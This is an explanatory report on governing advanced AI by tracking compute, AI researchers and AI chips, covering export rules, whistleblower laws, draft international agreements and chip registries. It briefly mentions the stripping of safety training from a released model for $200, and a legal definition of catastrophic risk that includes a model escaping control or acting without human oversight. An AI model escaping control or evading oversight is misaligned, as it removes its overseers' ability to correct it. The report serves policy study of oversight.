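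The second recommendation was for at least one AI laboratory to account for all the compute used in a single project, as a trial. An auditor could then compare the total with the capacity of the laboratory's machines. If the machines could have performed twice as many operations as the project used, the auditor would know to ask about the other half. The third recommendation was for governments to buy more compute for academics, so that people with no financial interest could test companies' claims.

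The accounting proposal resembles what later writers meant by tracking cluster use, but it was much more modest. There was no standard way to measure compute, partly because chips can work at several levels of precision, and Brundage and colleagues did not want to require comprehensive reports from everyone. They also acknowledged that exposing a false claim achieves little if the company that made it is too powerful to correct. Their comments on cloud providers had more influence on later policy. Even large AI laboratories rented much of their compute, so a few providers could observe much of its use. These providers also already ran know-your-customer checks that they could extend to AI.

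### Four properties of compute

In 2024 Sastry and colleagues combined these ideas into a general case for governing AI through compute. Part of their case is that compute matters, because being easy to track is not enough reason to track something. According to them, the compute used to train notable systems grew by a factor of 350 million in 13 years. Developers kept paying for more because of scaling laws, which are observed patterns in how a model's errors decrease as compute, data and model size increase. These laws predict particular skills less reliably, since such skills can appear suddenly. A large training run is therefore good evidence that a model will be generally capable, but weak evidence that it will have a specific skill such as breaking into a computer network.

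The other part of the case is that tracking compute is feasible. Sastry and colleagues base this on four properties.

Compute is *detectable* because large clusters need large buildings, cooling and a lot of electricity. A big data centre can cost billions of dollars, and its builder has to apply for permits and a power supply. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 140 data centres in the world had a capacity above 100 megawatts in 2023, few enough for a small team to check one by one. But most large data centres contained general-purpose computers, so a satellite picture alone could not identify the ones that trained AI. An owner might also hide a cluster underground or inside a factory, at extra cost.

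Computing hardware is *excludable*: whoever physically possesses a chip can stop others from using it, if necessary by unplugging it. While one developer is using a chip at full capacity, nobody else can use that capacity. Algorithms and data are harder to restrict because anyone who has a copy can easily make another. In the 1970s, the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm. But keeping people away from large clusters does not stop them from using or modifying AI models that have already been released. After Meta made its Llama 2 Chat model available for anyone to download, researchers removed its safety training with one graphics processor and $200.

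Computing power is *quantifiable* because an inspector can count chips, look up their speed and calculate how long a given training run would take. Comparing two research teams is much harder. But the number of operations measures the effort that goes into training a model, which may not match how dangerous the model is. AlphaFold 2, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins better than human experts can, needed fewer than 10²³ operations, less than a hundredth of the estimate for GPT-4. The 2023 executive order addressed this by setting a separate threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences. That works for dangers officials have already thought of, but each new kind of specialised danger would need its own threshold.

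Finally, compute has a *concentrated supply chain*. Gwern had based his argument about chip factories on the same fact. In 2020, TSMC had about 90% of the contract market for the most advanced chips, and Samsung had the rest. For comparison, each good that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has 6 to 59 manufacturers. Newcomers cannot easily enter the chip market, because the machines that print the finest circuits took decades and billions of dollars to develop. An overseer can therefore count chips at a few factories before the chips spread around the world.

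This last property depends most on politics. When the United States restricted chip exports to China in 2022, it gave Chinese companies a stronger reason to build a supply chain without American technology. China was already working towards one, and critics and supporters disagree about how much difference the restrictions made. But a government that uses a bottleneck to deny chips to a rival may lose the ability to count the rival's chips.

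### People, data and algorithms compared

Sastry and colleagues rate the other inputs on the same properties, along with the trained model that comes out at the end:

| | Compute | People | Data | Algorithms | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Medium | Low | Low | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Low | Medium | Medium | Low |
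| Concentrated supply | High | Medium | Low | Medium | High |

These ratings are judgements, and some could change. Algorithms, for example, have probably become more excludable, because leading companies publish much less about their methods than they did in 2019.

People are easier to detect than data and algorithms. A researcher has an employer and often a list of publications, while a new algorithm may exist only in a private file. People score worst on quantifiability. An overseer could count citations, but these favour older researchers, vary between fields, and are a poor measure of an engineer who keeps a training run going and never publishes.

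One of the main reasons for preferring hardware, which is not in the table, is that chips have no right to privacy. Sastry and colleagues write that civil liberties, including privacy and freedom of association, rightly limit how far governments can go in controlling talent. Even with a perfect measure of research skill, many people would still rather register machines than scientists. However, a list of chips cannot show that a group with a new idea has just left a university.

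### The idea reaches the public

Most of this discussion was among specialists until 2023, when two very different groups brought compute tracking into public debate.

In the TIME article *The Open Letter on AI Doesn't Go Far Enough*, Yudkowsky (2023) wrote that building superhuman AI under current conditions would very likely kill everyone. In a passage that Data Center Dynamics quoted, he called on governments to shut down all large clusters and training runs, indefinitely and worldwide, with no exceptions for governments and militaries. They would cap the compute anyone could use for training and lower the cap over the years as algorithms became more efficient. He also wanted them to "track all GPUs [graphics processors] sold." If a country outside the agreement built a cluster, he wanted the others to be willing to destroy it by airstrike.

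On 22 May, less than two months later, OpenAI published its statement on superintelligence. Quartz's *OpenAI sees the IAEA as the future model for regulating* (2023) reported that Altman had asked Congress the week before for an agency to license large models. The statement went further and proposed an international authority like the nuclear inspectorate, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The new authority would inspect and audit projects above some threshold of capability or compute, and could restrict how they deployed their systems. Altman and colleagues wrote that "tracking compute and energy usage could go a long way", and that companies could begin voluntarily and individual countries could follow.

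Both texts treat compute as something governments can monitor. Yudkowsky wanted to use that monitoring to stop the technology, while Altman and his co-authors expected superintelligence to arrive and wanted to keep its development safe, perhaps by agreeing on a maximum rate of progress per year.

Their aims lead to different kinds of tracking. OpenAI's authority could ignore everyone below its threshold, much as Bostrom's government could watch only the leading projects. Under Yudkowsky's ban, a few thousand missing chips might be the start of an illegal cluster, so governments would have to account for every sale. Because his ceiling falls over time, they would also have to keep track of chips bought in numbers too small to matter at the time.

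The nuclear comparison supports both proposals up to a point. Sastry and colleagues note that inspectors have kept accounts of uranium for decades, and that the chip industry has fewer suppliers. But uranium's radioactivity helps inspectors find it at borders and match it to their records, and chips give off no such signal. Someone who obtains a leaked model can also skip the most expensive step, whereas a bomb design still leaves its holder needing enriched uranium.

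### Who would control the compute?

If advanced AI depends on compute, an authority that controls compute can decide who builds advanced AI. Adam Thierer and Jeremy Howard both criticised this kind of regulation in 2023, and Sastry and colleagues take the concern seriously. Large companies could influence the rules to keep out competitors. A government could use its power over computing to suppress dissent. If chips had a remote off switch, an attacker might learn to use it. Even monitoring alone is risky, because records of computing can reveal what people and companies are doing.

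The objection is weaker because power over advanced AI is already concentrated. A few companies own or rent the largest clusters, and without oversight they answer mainly to their investors and customers. But state oversight does not necessarily disperse that power. It may just move it to the state, or combine state and corporate power if officials and companies become close.

Sastry and colleagues propose several limits, the most important of which is to exclude small-scale computing and non-AI chips. They wrote that a run of 10²⁶ operations would cost at least $100 million on rented machines, though their own assumptions about price and speed imply about $500 million. At either price, no private person and hardly any university would come near the threshold, so this limit protects most people from surveillance of their computing, at least at first.

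This limit may be hard to keep, though. As chips get cheaper, a fixed threshold covers more organisations. As algorithms improve, dangerous models need less compute, so a government worried about them will want to lower the threshold, as Yudkowsky proposed. Sastry and colleagues resist this. They accept that some risky capabilities will eventually be possible on hardware that nobody oversees, and they want society to use the time before then to build defences. Their position is consistent, but it means the limit protects freedom only as long as governments tolerate some danger.

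They also recommend techniques that protect privacy. Ideally, a regulator would learn only whether a computation complied with the rules. If such techniques work, they would reduce the risk of spying and leaked trade secrets. They would not protect a developer from unfair rules written to exclude it, because its computations would still be reported as noncompliant.

Sastry and colleagues want governments to review thresholds and lists of controlled chips at least once a year, because both go out of date quickly. A review can extend a control or remove one that has become pointless or too broad. The companies with the most at stake will probably send the most lobbyists to these reviews.

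These limits are a fairly good answer to the objection when the policy is a duty to report very large clusters and training runs. A government that misused such a register could do real harm, but it would need further powers to stop anyone from building AI. The limits are not enough for licences and remote off switches, because critics fear the power to refuse itself, and the regulator keeps that power even if it applies it only to large companies and reviews it every year. For these policies, much depends on the courts, internal inspectors and whistleblower protections that Sastry and colleagues also recommend. They want these safeguards in legislation where possible, which would be harder to revoke than the 2023 executive order was.

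## Keeping track of AI researchers

Efforts to track AI researchers have so far been more piecemeal than the monitoring by intelligence agencies that Bostrom expected. Research groups count AI researchers from public records. The United States restricts which technology foreign researchers may see, and China reportedly restricts where its own researchers may travel. A few laws protect employees who report dangers. Draft international agreements would let inspectors interview staff, and one would ban some AI research.

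### Counting researchers from public records

A talent tracker counts researchers by country or employer, using papers, CVs and professional profiles. The best-known example is the Global AI Talent Tracker from MacroPolo, then a research group at the Paulson Institute in Chicago. Its analysts looked up where researchers with papers accepted at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, had studied and where they worked. They used the country of a person's first degree as a proxy for country of origin. By this measure, China produced 47% of leading AI researchers in 2022, up from 29% in 2019.

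Such figures help a government decide whom to admit or train. They are much less useful for finding a secret project, because the sample includes only people who publish, and those who join such a project can keep listing their old employer on their profile.

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) tried a count closer to what an overseer needs. They added up the contributors that companies had credited on six AI models, from 168 for Kimi K2 to 1,135 for Gemini 1.5, and got 2,708. They estimated about 5,000 researchers at the top companies altogether, since the count left out Anthropic and xAI, which had not published enough detail. The estimate is rough because the lists come from different years, each company decides whom to credit, and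 someone who changed jobs could appear twice.

They also estimated the size of other groups that an overseer might want to watch:

| Group | Approximate size |
|---|---|
| People whom one laboratory head would trust to develop a frontier model | Under 150 |
| Technical staff at the top AI companies | 5,000 |
| Attendees of top AI conferences | 70,000 |
| Employees of the main AI hardware companies | 1 million |
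| People with at least basic technical knowledge of AI | Millions to tens of millions |

A government could plausibly know where 5,000 people work, but knowing this for ten million would require the mass surveillance that earlier writers discussed. The feasibility of tracking AI researchers therefore depends on whether it is enough to track the few thousand at the top.

Contributor lists are also available only as long as companies publish them. But an observer who already knows the names can learn something when those names disappear. In 1940, the Soviet physicists Georgy Flerov and Konstantin Petrzhak discovered that uranium nuclei sometimes split spontaneously. Early in 1942 Flerov, by then an air force lieutenant, visited a university library in Voronezh to see how foreign physicists had responded to the discovery. He found that leading American and British physicists had stopped publishing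 on nuclear fission. He correctly concluded that the United States was secretly working on a bomb, and in April he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme. Moscow also had other warnings, since Soviet spies had already reported on British bomb research.

His inference worked because physicists had published freely until then, the missing authors were famous, and there was no obvious innocent explanation. He could conclude that a programme probably existed, but not where it was or how close it was to success. The same reasoning is weaker for AI because leading companies already keep their methods secret for commercial reasons, so a well-known laboratory that stops publishing may be protecting a product. It would be more suspicious if several university researchers, with nothing to sell, stopped publishing on the same topic in the same year.

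### Export rules and travel limits

*§ 734.13 Export*, a regulation of the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), treats the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. Lawyers call this a "deemed export". A company that needs a licence to send a chip design to China therefore also needs one to show the design to a Chinese citizen in its California office.

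An employer that follows the deemed-export rule has to know its workers' nationalities and which files they can open. Its licence applications give the government a partial record of who works on what, but that record has large gaps. BIS's *Deemed Exports* explains that the rule exempts US citizens, permanent residents and certain protected people. It also exempts fundamental research, meaning research whose results scientists ordinarily publish. A professor who publishes a much better training algorithm needs no licence, and a team of US citizens could build a superintelligence without filing a deemed-export application.

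On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department used its export powers to order Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order arrived at 5:21 pm, contained no specific details of the security concern, and applied to the company's own foreign employees. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that Anthropic could not block only foreign users at such short notice, so it disabled the models for everyone.

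On 26 June, a second letter exempted Anthropic's foreign staff and some trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Four days later, the department withdrew the requirement entirely. Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes the letter, which explicitly includes deemed exports. But Lau, Frame and Lennett's *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) notes that the department reserved the right to reconsider.

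The legal basis for the order was doubtful. Mayer Brown points out that BIS had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export, and that Congress was still considering a bill to let BIS regulate remote access. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued. The order showed that Anthropic, a leading AI company, could not quickly sort its users by nationality, although the government did not issue it to track anyone.

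China has reportedly restricted travel by AI researchers. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* reports that staff at the AI company DeepSeek began handing in their passports in March 2025, shortly after its R1 model drew worldwide attention. Around the same time, officials in Beijing, Shanghai and Zhejiang warned leading AI researchers and executives against visiting the United States. GZERO Media's *China warns AI executives over US travel*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report, describes the warning as advice, not a formal ban. Officials reportedly feared that the travellers might reveal technical information, or that the United States might detain them as leverage in negotiations.

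By May 2026 the limits reportedly went further. People doing strategically important AI work at private firms, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, needed official approval to travel abroad, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *China restricts travel for top AI talent* (Nusca, 2026). The report mentions founders, researchers and executives, but it is unclear whether seniority or role decides who needs approval. China had already stopped the co-founders of Manus, an AI company that Meta had agreed to buy for $2 billion, from leaving the country. These travel limits are known mainly from the press, but *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy* (Australian Institute of International Affairs) describes a related set of published rules on outbound investment, in effect since 1 July 2026, that restrict companies from sending technical staff across borders.

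A government that requires such approvals must decide who is important enough to need one, so it probably has at least an informal list of leading AI researchers. The restrictions also make it harder for anyone else to keep such a list. A researcher who stays in their own country does not meet foreign colleagues at conferences abroad, and cannot easily talk to a foreign official or seek asylum. Many verification methods in draft AI agreements depend on those contacts.

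Travel limits can also drive away the people they are meant to keep. Nusca quotes Damien Ma, director of Carnegie China, who said that "carrots are more important than sticks" for retaining talent. The Australian Institute of International Affairs similarly advises Western countries to keep their researchers with better funding and carefully designed security rules rather than copy China's controls.

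### Protecting insiders who report

Employees can tell an overseer things that no public record contains, but they may lose a great deal by doing so. In 2024 the OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) says that the law offered him little protection. In June 2024, he and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter about protecting whistleblowers. Ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, but the signatories worried about dangers that no law yet prohibited.

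California has since partly closed this gap. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation. The law applies to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and has stricter rules for those with annual revenue above $500 million.

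LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that any employee of a covered developer can report a violation of the law, for example if the company misleads the public about catastrophic risks or hides a serious safety incident. Employees responsible for managing the risk of such incidents can also report a catastrophic danger even when no one has broken a law. They can report to California's attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the employee who made the report, and inform the board every quarter.

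If an employee sues over retaliation, the employer has to prove that it had a legitimate reason for its action. The California Legislature also allowed employees who win to recover their lawyers' fees. These rules matter because retaliation is hard to prove. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and gave another reason, which she disputes, and an outsider cannot tell who is right.

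SB 53 could help with tracking as well as safety. If a large developer secretly trained a model above the threshold and failed to publish the safety framework that the law requires, any employee could report it. The protection has several limits, however:

- It excludes contractors, although AI companies often hire them to test models for dangerous behaviour.
- A catastrophic risk must threaten more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. LawAI notes that New York's general whistleblower law covers a serious danger to even one person.
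- The risk must also involve certain weapons, a crime or cyberattack that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or a model that escapes control. A cyberattack that a person directs does not count, however large it is.
- The state can fine a company only $10,000 for each act of retaliation, a trivial sum for a business with revenue above $500 million. A lawsuit by the employee is a more serious threat.

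Another problem is that a report may not lead to action. California's attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when a danger breaks no law. The AI news site Transformer's article *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* cites a survey of employees at leading laboratories by the AI Whistleblower Initiative. No respondent was confident that the government would understand their concerns and act on them. People who answer such a survey may be unusually worried, but a regulator with few AI experts would probably struggle to assess a technical warning.

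The EU's AI Act extends the EU's general whistleblower protections to people who report breaches of the Act, and to their family members. In the United States, the proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would cover contractors and former employees. It would protect reports about security weaknesses that might let foreign entities steal AI technology, and about a company's failure to respond to a specific danger. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the bill in May 2025 and tried to speed it through the Senate in late September 2026. It was still pending in early November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

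Another federal proposal could weaken the Californian law. Mondaq's *Congress Takes Aim At AI* describes a draft bill from June 2026, the Great American AI Act, that would protect whistleblowers but also override state rules on AI development for three years. If the override covered the transparency duties in SB 53, Californian employees could no longer base a protected report on a breach of those duties.

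### What staff can reveal that hardware cannot

Whistleblowing has a larger role in proposals for agreements between states. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check how a country uses large amounts of compute. Three rely on features in the chips or on devices attached to them. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence work. Baker and colleagues, who interviewed 18 experts, think each method could verify compliance on its own if fully developed, so a country that defeated one would still face the others.

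The main advantage of methods that rely on people is that they can reveal undeclared sites. An electrician who worked at a military base, for example, can report a data centre there that a power meter in a registered data centre could not detect. People can also explain the purpose of a computation or report that a manager told them to falsify a log. States could start using these methods soon, while hardware methods need substantial research before anyone can rely on them against a determined cheat.

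Their main weakness is that nobody knows how well they would work. A whistleblower programme depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are. Suppose that each of *n* participants has a probability *p* of reporting it, and that they decide independently. The chance of at least one report is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each of 500 participants has a 1% chance of reporting a violation, the chance that at least one reports it is over 99%. With ten participants, it is below 10%. If the government picks 500 especially loyal people, each with a 0.01% chance of reporting, it is about 5%. These figures assume that participants decide independently, which real people do not. Fear can keep a whole team from reporting, and a government can divide the work so that few participants know they are breaking an agreement.

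These methods are therefore better suited to large projects. Baker and colleagues consider only operations that use thousands of AI chips for several months, which normally involve many engineers, technicians and suppliers. A project in which a few theorists look for a more efficient algorithm would have far fewer potential witnesses.

In interviews, inspectors can ask several employees the same questions and look for contradictions. This works only if the employees cannot lie consistently. Better lie detection might help, but Baker and colleagues warn that governments could abuse it. Even an accurate test would produce many false alarms when few people are guilty. A test that wrongly flagged 1% of honest people would flag about 50 out of 5,000 honest researchers, or about 700 out of 70,000.

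Another difficulty is that scientists may not dare to speak honestly in front of their own government's officials. The UN Security Council tried to address this in Iraq in 2002 with Resolution 1441, which let weapons inspectors interview scientists without Iraqi observers and take the scientists and their families abroad. But many scientists were reluctant to talk without a witness, perhaps because a private conversation could look like betrayal.

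Intelligence agencies can recruit informants, intercept messages and break into computers without the other side's permission. But they often cannot show their evidence to anyone else without endangering the source. If the United States relied on one informant's word to accuse China of running a secret project, other countries would have to decide whether to trust the United States.

### MIRI's proposed research restrictions

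Scher and colleagues propose much more than monitoring people who work with large clusters. Their draft agreement, which a coalition led by the United States and China would run, caps the size of training runs and restricts research. They argue that a cap alone would not stay effective. Each year, better algorithms cut the computation needed to reach a given capability to about a third, so home computers might eventually be enough to train a dangerous model.

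The restricted research falls into four categories:

- training methods that make general-purpose AI much more capable, or much cheaper to develop
- methods for training across scattered sites outside monitored facilities, or for evading the limits on training runs
- advances in manufacturing AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

The draft permits and encourages work on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis or climate modelling, as long as it does not advance general abilities. A new international office, the Research Controls division, would sort restricted research into "controlled" work, which may continue under monitoring, and "banned" work. Countries would have to prevent banned research, and could not fund, teach or publish it. The rules could also cover approaches other than machine learning if they seemed likely to lead to superintelligence.

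A domestic agency in each country would stay in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields and tell them where the limits are. To check on one another, the United States and China could interview people who used to do restricted research or who now work close to it. The researcher's home country could send someone to the interview, officially to prevent misconduct, but this would recreate the problem that inspectors faced in Iraq. The Research Controls division could also monitor where these people work, and the two countries could place auditors in high-risk organisations, such as former AI companies.

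The draft does not set specific punishments. Countries would have to pass laws with penalties that match the severity of the violation and are strong enough to deter it. In their commentary, Scher and colleagues say the penalties may need to be severe. They point to the fines and prison terms in the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, and suggest that countries might consider treating deliberate attempts to build superintelligence as a crime against humanity.

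Whistleblowers would get much more protection than SB 53 offers. The protection would also cover contractors, suppliers, public officials and family members at risk. Confidentiality agreements could not prevent anyone from reporting. Countries would offer whistleblowers and their families asylum, travel documents and safe transit. Countries could also pay whistleblowers, although Scher and colleagues concede that this might look like bribing citizens to betray their country.

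### The precedent of nuclear scientists

Governments have tried several of these methods on nuclear scientists. Near the end of the Second World War, the British and American Alsos Mission captured German nuclear scientists, partly to keep them and their work from the Soviet Union. The 1946 Atomic Energy Act made information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone produced it, even outside the government, unless officials decided to release it. Lawyers call this the "born secret" doctrine.

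After the Soviet Union collapsed, other governments worried that unemployed weapons scientists might sell their skills. The International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994, paid them to do peaceful research. The program also gave the center's funders a good idea of where the scientists were and what they were doing. A 1992 US law offered up to 750 visas to former Soviet scientists with expertise in weapons or other advanced technology.

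These examples show that a state can keep track of a group of scientists, especially when it offers them work. They are weaker evidence that a complete ban would work. Weapons scientists mostly worked for governments, and a bomb also required uranium or plutonium, so secrecy was only one of several barriers. AI expertise is already spread across private companies and universities in many countries. Scher and colleagues admit that this makes a ban challenging, and that a few people with ordinary computers could pursue some alternative approaches to AI.

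Flerov's letter points to another problem. When physicists stopped publishing, they hid their results but revealed that the subject mattered. A public list of banned AI research would similarly show a government outside the agreement which ideas experts consider most promising.

### Objections to watching researchers

Researchers have to know what the law forbids, but the draft's categories are vague. They depend on whether a method would "significantly" increase capabilities or "dramatically" reduce the resources needed, which researchers often cannot know until they have tried it. Exempting particular applications helps less than it seems to, because a method developed for one application can improve others. The inventors of the Transformer tested it mainly on translation, so their project might have qualified as permitted work until the Transformer turned out to improve many other applications.

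Scher and colleagues would let researchers ask the Research Controls division for a ruling, and let the division revise its definitions. The US nuclear security agency makes similar decisions about weapons secrets. Rulings would help a cautious researcher with a specific plan, but would do less for someone who discovers a forbidden method by accident. The draft includes a secure channel for reporting such discoveries but does not promise immunity, so a frightened researcher might delete the results instead.

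Bans on research also restrict freedom of inquiry and of speech. It is unclear whether the born secret doctrine in the United States is constitutional. In 1979 the government tried to stop the magazine The Progressive from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule. Scher and colleagues agree that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but argue that this ban is necessary to make the cap on training runs last.

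Their defence of the ban depends on their view of the danger. If continued research has a 10% chance of killing everyone, which they present as a common expert estimate, banning a narrow field is a small sacrifice. Someone who thinks the risk is far smaller, or that superintelligence is very distant, has little reason to accept the ban. A government could also share their view of the danger and still doubt that the ban would remain narrow, since the ban's administrators could add new fields.

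The monitoring proposed in the draft would intrude on people who have done nothing wrong, including former researchers whose work was legal at the time and people in neighbouring fields who have never done restricted research. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that authoritarian governments could misuse the tracking of researchers. They argue that having no agreement would be worse, because perhaps one to ten people would then control the first superintelligence. They propose narrow powers, multilateral control and transparency as safeguards.

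The comparison is a reason to prevent superintelligence, but it does not show that these safeguards would protect a researcher. A Chinese scientist who talks frankly to American interviewers would depend on her government to respect the agreement. That government reportedly already decides whether people in her position can travel, and the agreement would give it an international justification for watching them. The draft forbids retaliation against whistleblowers, but the agreement's governing council, on which China would have a seat, would have to detect the retaliation and agree to act.

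Strict controls could also make researchers less willing to cooperate with overseers, who would have to rely on them for most of what they learn about secret research. Scher and colleagues expect most researchers to obey the law and want steady jobs, so they think ending the funding and publication of dangerous research would achieve a lot. That seems plausible for most of the 5,000 people at the top companies. But those who believe superintelligence would be hugely beneficial may see the ban as a mistake and feel justified in ignoring it.

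Paying former AI researchers to do other work, as the International Science and Technology Center did for weapons scientists, would reduce this resistance and give overseers regular contact with the researchers. It would also be expensive, because governments would have to compete with some of the highest salaries in the technology industry, and researchers willing to give up nearly $2 million in equity, as Kokotajlo was, are unusual.

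## Keeping track of who buys AI chips and where the chips are

An AI chip passes through several companies between the factory and the data centre, and an overseer can ask for a record at each handover. The United States already collects some of these records because it restricts exports of advanced chips. But these restrictions are meant to keep chips away from China and certain other countries, so the records contain much less about chips that stay in the United States.

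### From the factory to disposal

A complete record would follow a chip through six stages:

| Stage | What a record would show | What existed in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Maker | How many chips of each type exist, and who designed them | US checks on chip designers, with quarterly reports for some |
| Server assembler | Which chips are in which server | US export licences for servers as well as chips |
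| Distributor | Who took delivery, and where | Licence applications, and monthly reports on some exports |
| Buyer | Where the chips are and who uses them | Customer checks, and Nvidia's location software at some companies |
| Resale | The new owner and location | US licences for many transfers abroad |
| Disposal | Which chips no longer work | Little in the export rules |

Counting chips is easiest at the few factories that make them. The law firm ArentFox Schiff describes a US rule that presumes an advanced chip leaving a factory or packaging company is a restricted data-centre chip, unless it comes from an approved designer. Designers with a provisional "authorised" status face extra checks and quarterly reports. The rule makes it harder for a prohibited customer to order chips through an unknown design firm.

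Chips can become hard to track once they are assembled into servers. The shipping papers for a server with eight chips may list only the server, so the assembler has to record which chips are in it. Resale is harder to track because the original seller isn't involved and may never hear of it.

An owner could hide working chips by reporting them as scrap. At a site with 100,000 chips, overstating the annual failure rate by two percentage points would hide 2,000 chips a year. An overseer would therefore want to see the failed chips, or proof that they were destroyed.

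### How a chip registry would work

Sastry and colleagues, among others, have suggested an international registry of AI chips. Each entry would list a chip's identifier, model, owner and location. The seller and the buyer would each report any transfer, so neither could falsify the entry alone.

A serial number printed on the casing is a poor identifier because anyone can copy it onto another chip. A secret cryptographic key inside the chip is better. An inspector sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with the key, and the inspector checks the signature against the chip's public key in the registry. A chip with only a copied serial number could not produce the signature. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) reports that advanced AI chips already contain unique cryptographic identifiers that they can use to authenticate themselves. Chip makers could therefore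 probably register many existing chips without modifying them.

Inspectors could check a random sample of chips instead of every chip. The formula for the chance of at least one whistleblower also approximates the chance that the sample includes at least one missing chip, if *p* is the share of chips missing and *n* is the sample size. A sample of 300 has a 95% chance of revealing that an owner has diverted 1% of its chips, and a sample of about 3,000 has the same chance of revealing a diversion of 0.1%. The required sample size depends on the share of chips missing and hardly at all on the size of the site, so inspecting a very large cluster need not take much longer than inspecting a medium-sized one.

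The inspector has to choose the entries on the spot, since an owner who knew the sample in advance could make sure those chips were present. An owner with two sites might also move chips from one to the other between visits. Inspectors could prevent this by visiting both at once or by having the sampled chips at both sites sign a message at the same moment. A missing chip may just be away for repair, but the owner should be able to show where it is.

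A more serious limitation is that sampling can reveal when registered chips are missing from the building, but cannot find chips that were never registered. These would include the output of a secret factory and, at first, every chip sold before the registry began. Manufacturers could supply their old sales records, but those records name the first buyer, who may have resold the chips years ago.

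### Export licences as a partial record

The American system began as trade restrictions. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) traces it to October 2022. BIS, the Commerce Department's export-control agency, has since repeatedly expanded controls on advanced chips and the equipment for making them. An exporter that needs a licence has to tell BIS what it wants to send and to whom, so each application also records a planned sale.

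In November 2023, BIS began to require a licence for chip sales anywhere in the world to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent company, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. Until then, a Chinese company might have bought chips through a subsidiary in a country without restrictions. The trade-law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg notes that exporters also had to notify the government about certain chips just below the restricted level of performance.

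The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 was much broader. Its main parts, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors*, were a worldwide licence requirement for advanced chips, controls on the parameters of closed AI models, and a special status for data centres that met security standards. Despite several exceptions, the rule would have given BIS records of large chip sales to most of the world, the closest the United States has come to a global register. Companies generally had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but that month, after protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

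After the withdrawal, exporters asked whether part of the 2023 licence requirement still applied, because the Diffusion Rule had moved that part to a different section of the regulations. The Bureau of Industry and Security said that it did in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued on 31 May 2026. By then a year had passed, and any exporter that had wrongly assumed the requirement no longer applied would not have filed a licence application.

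Meanwhile, the administration had relaxed the rules for some sales to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force since 15 January, lets officials consider exports of Nvidia's H200 and similar or weaker chips case by case instead of normally refusing them. It sets a limit of 21,000 on a chip's total processing performance (TPP) and a second limit on memory speed. TPP is the chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. An H100 scores about 15,800 with either 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, so TPP avoids the ambiguity of plain operation counts, which vary with precision.

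An exporter that wants this treatment has to supply a good deal of information:

- the number of chips of that model it has shipped to customers in the United States
- evidence that total shipments to China and Macau will not exceed half that number
- a list of remote users who are in China, Russia, Iran or five other places, or whose parent companies are
- a description of how the recipient will check its customers and secure the chips
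- confirmation from an independent American laboratory that the chips match their description

The first item is unusual because it covers domestic sales, which need no export licence. It gives the government a total for the United States but not the buyers' names. The laboratory can test a sample from each batch, so its report confirms what kind of chip is leaving the country but not where each chip ends up.

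BIS expected only about 100 additional licence applications a year. But records that depend on trade are no longer produced once the trade stops. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that Nvidia had stopped selling licensed H200 chips to China by the time of its latest earnings call.

### The rule of November 2026

Chinese companies that could not buy advanced chips could still rent them in other countries. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 tries to prevent this by controlling the sale of chips to the data centres that rent them out. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. The rule also formally abolishes most of the Diffusion Rule.

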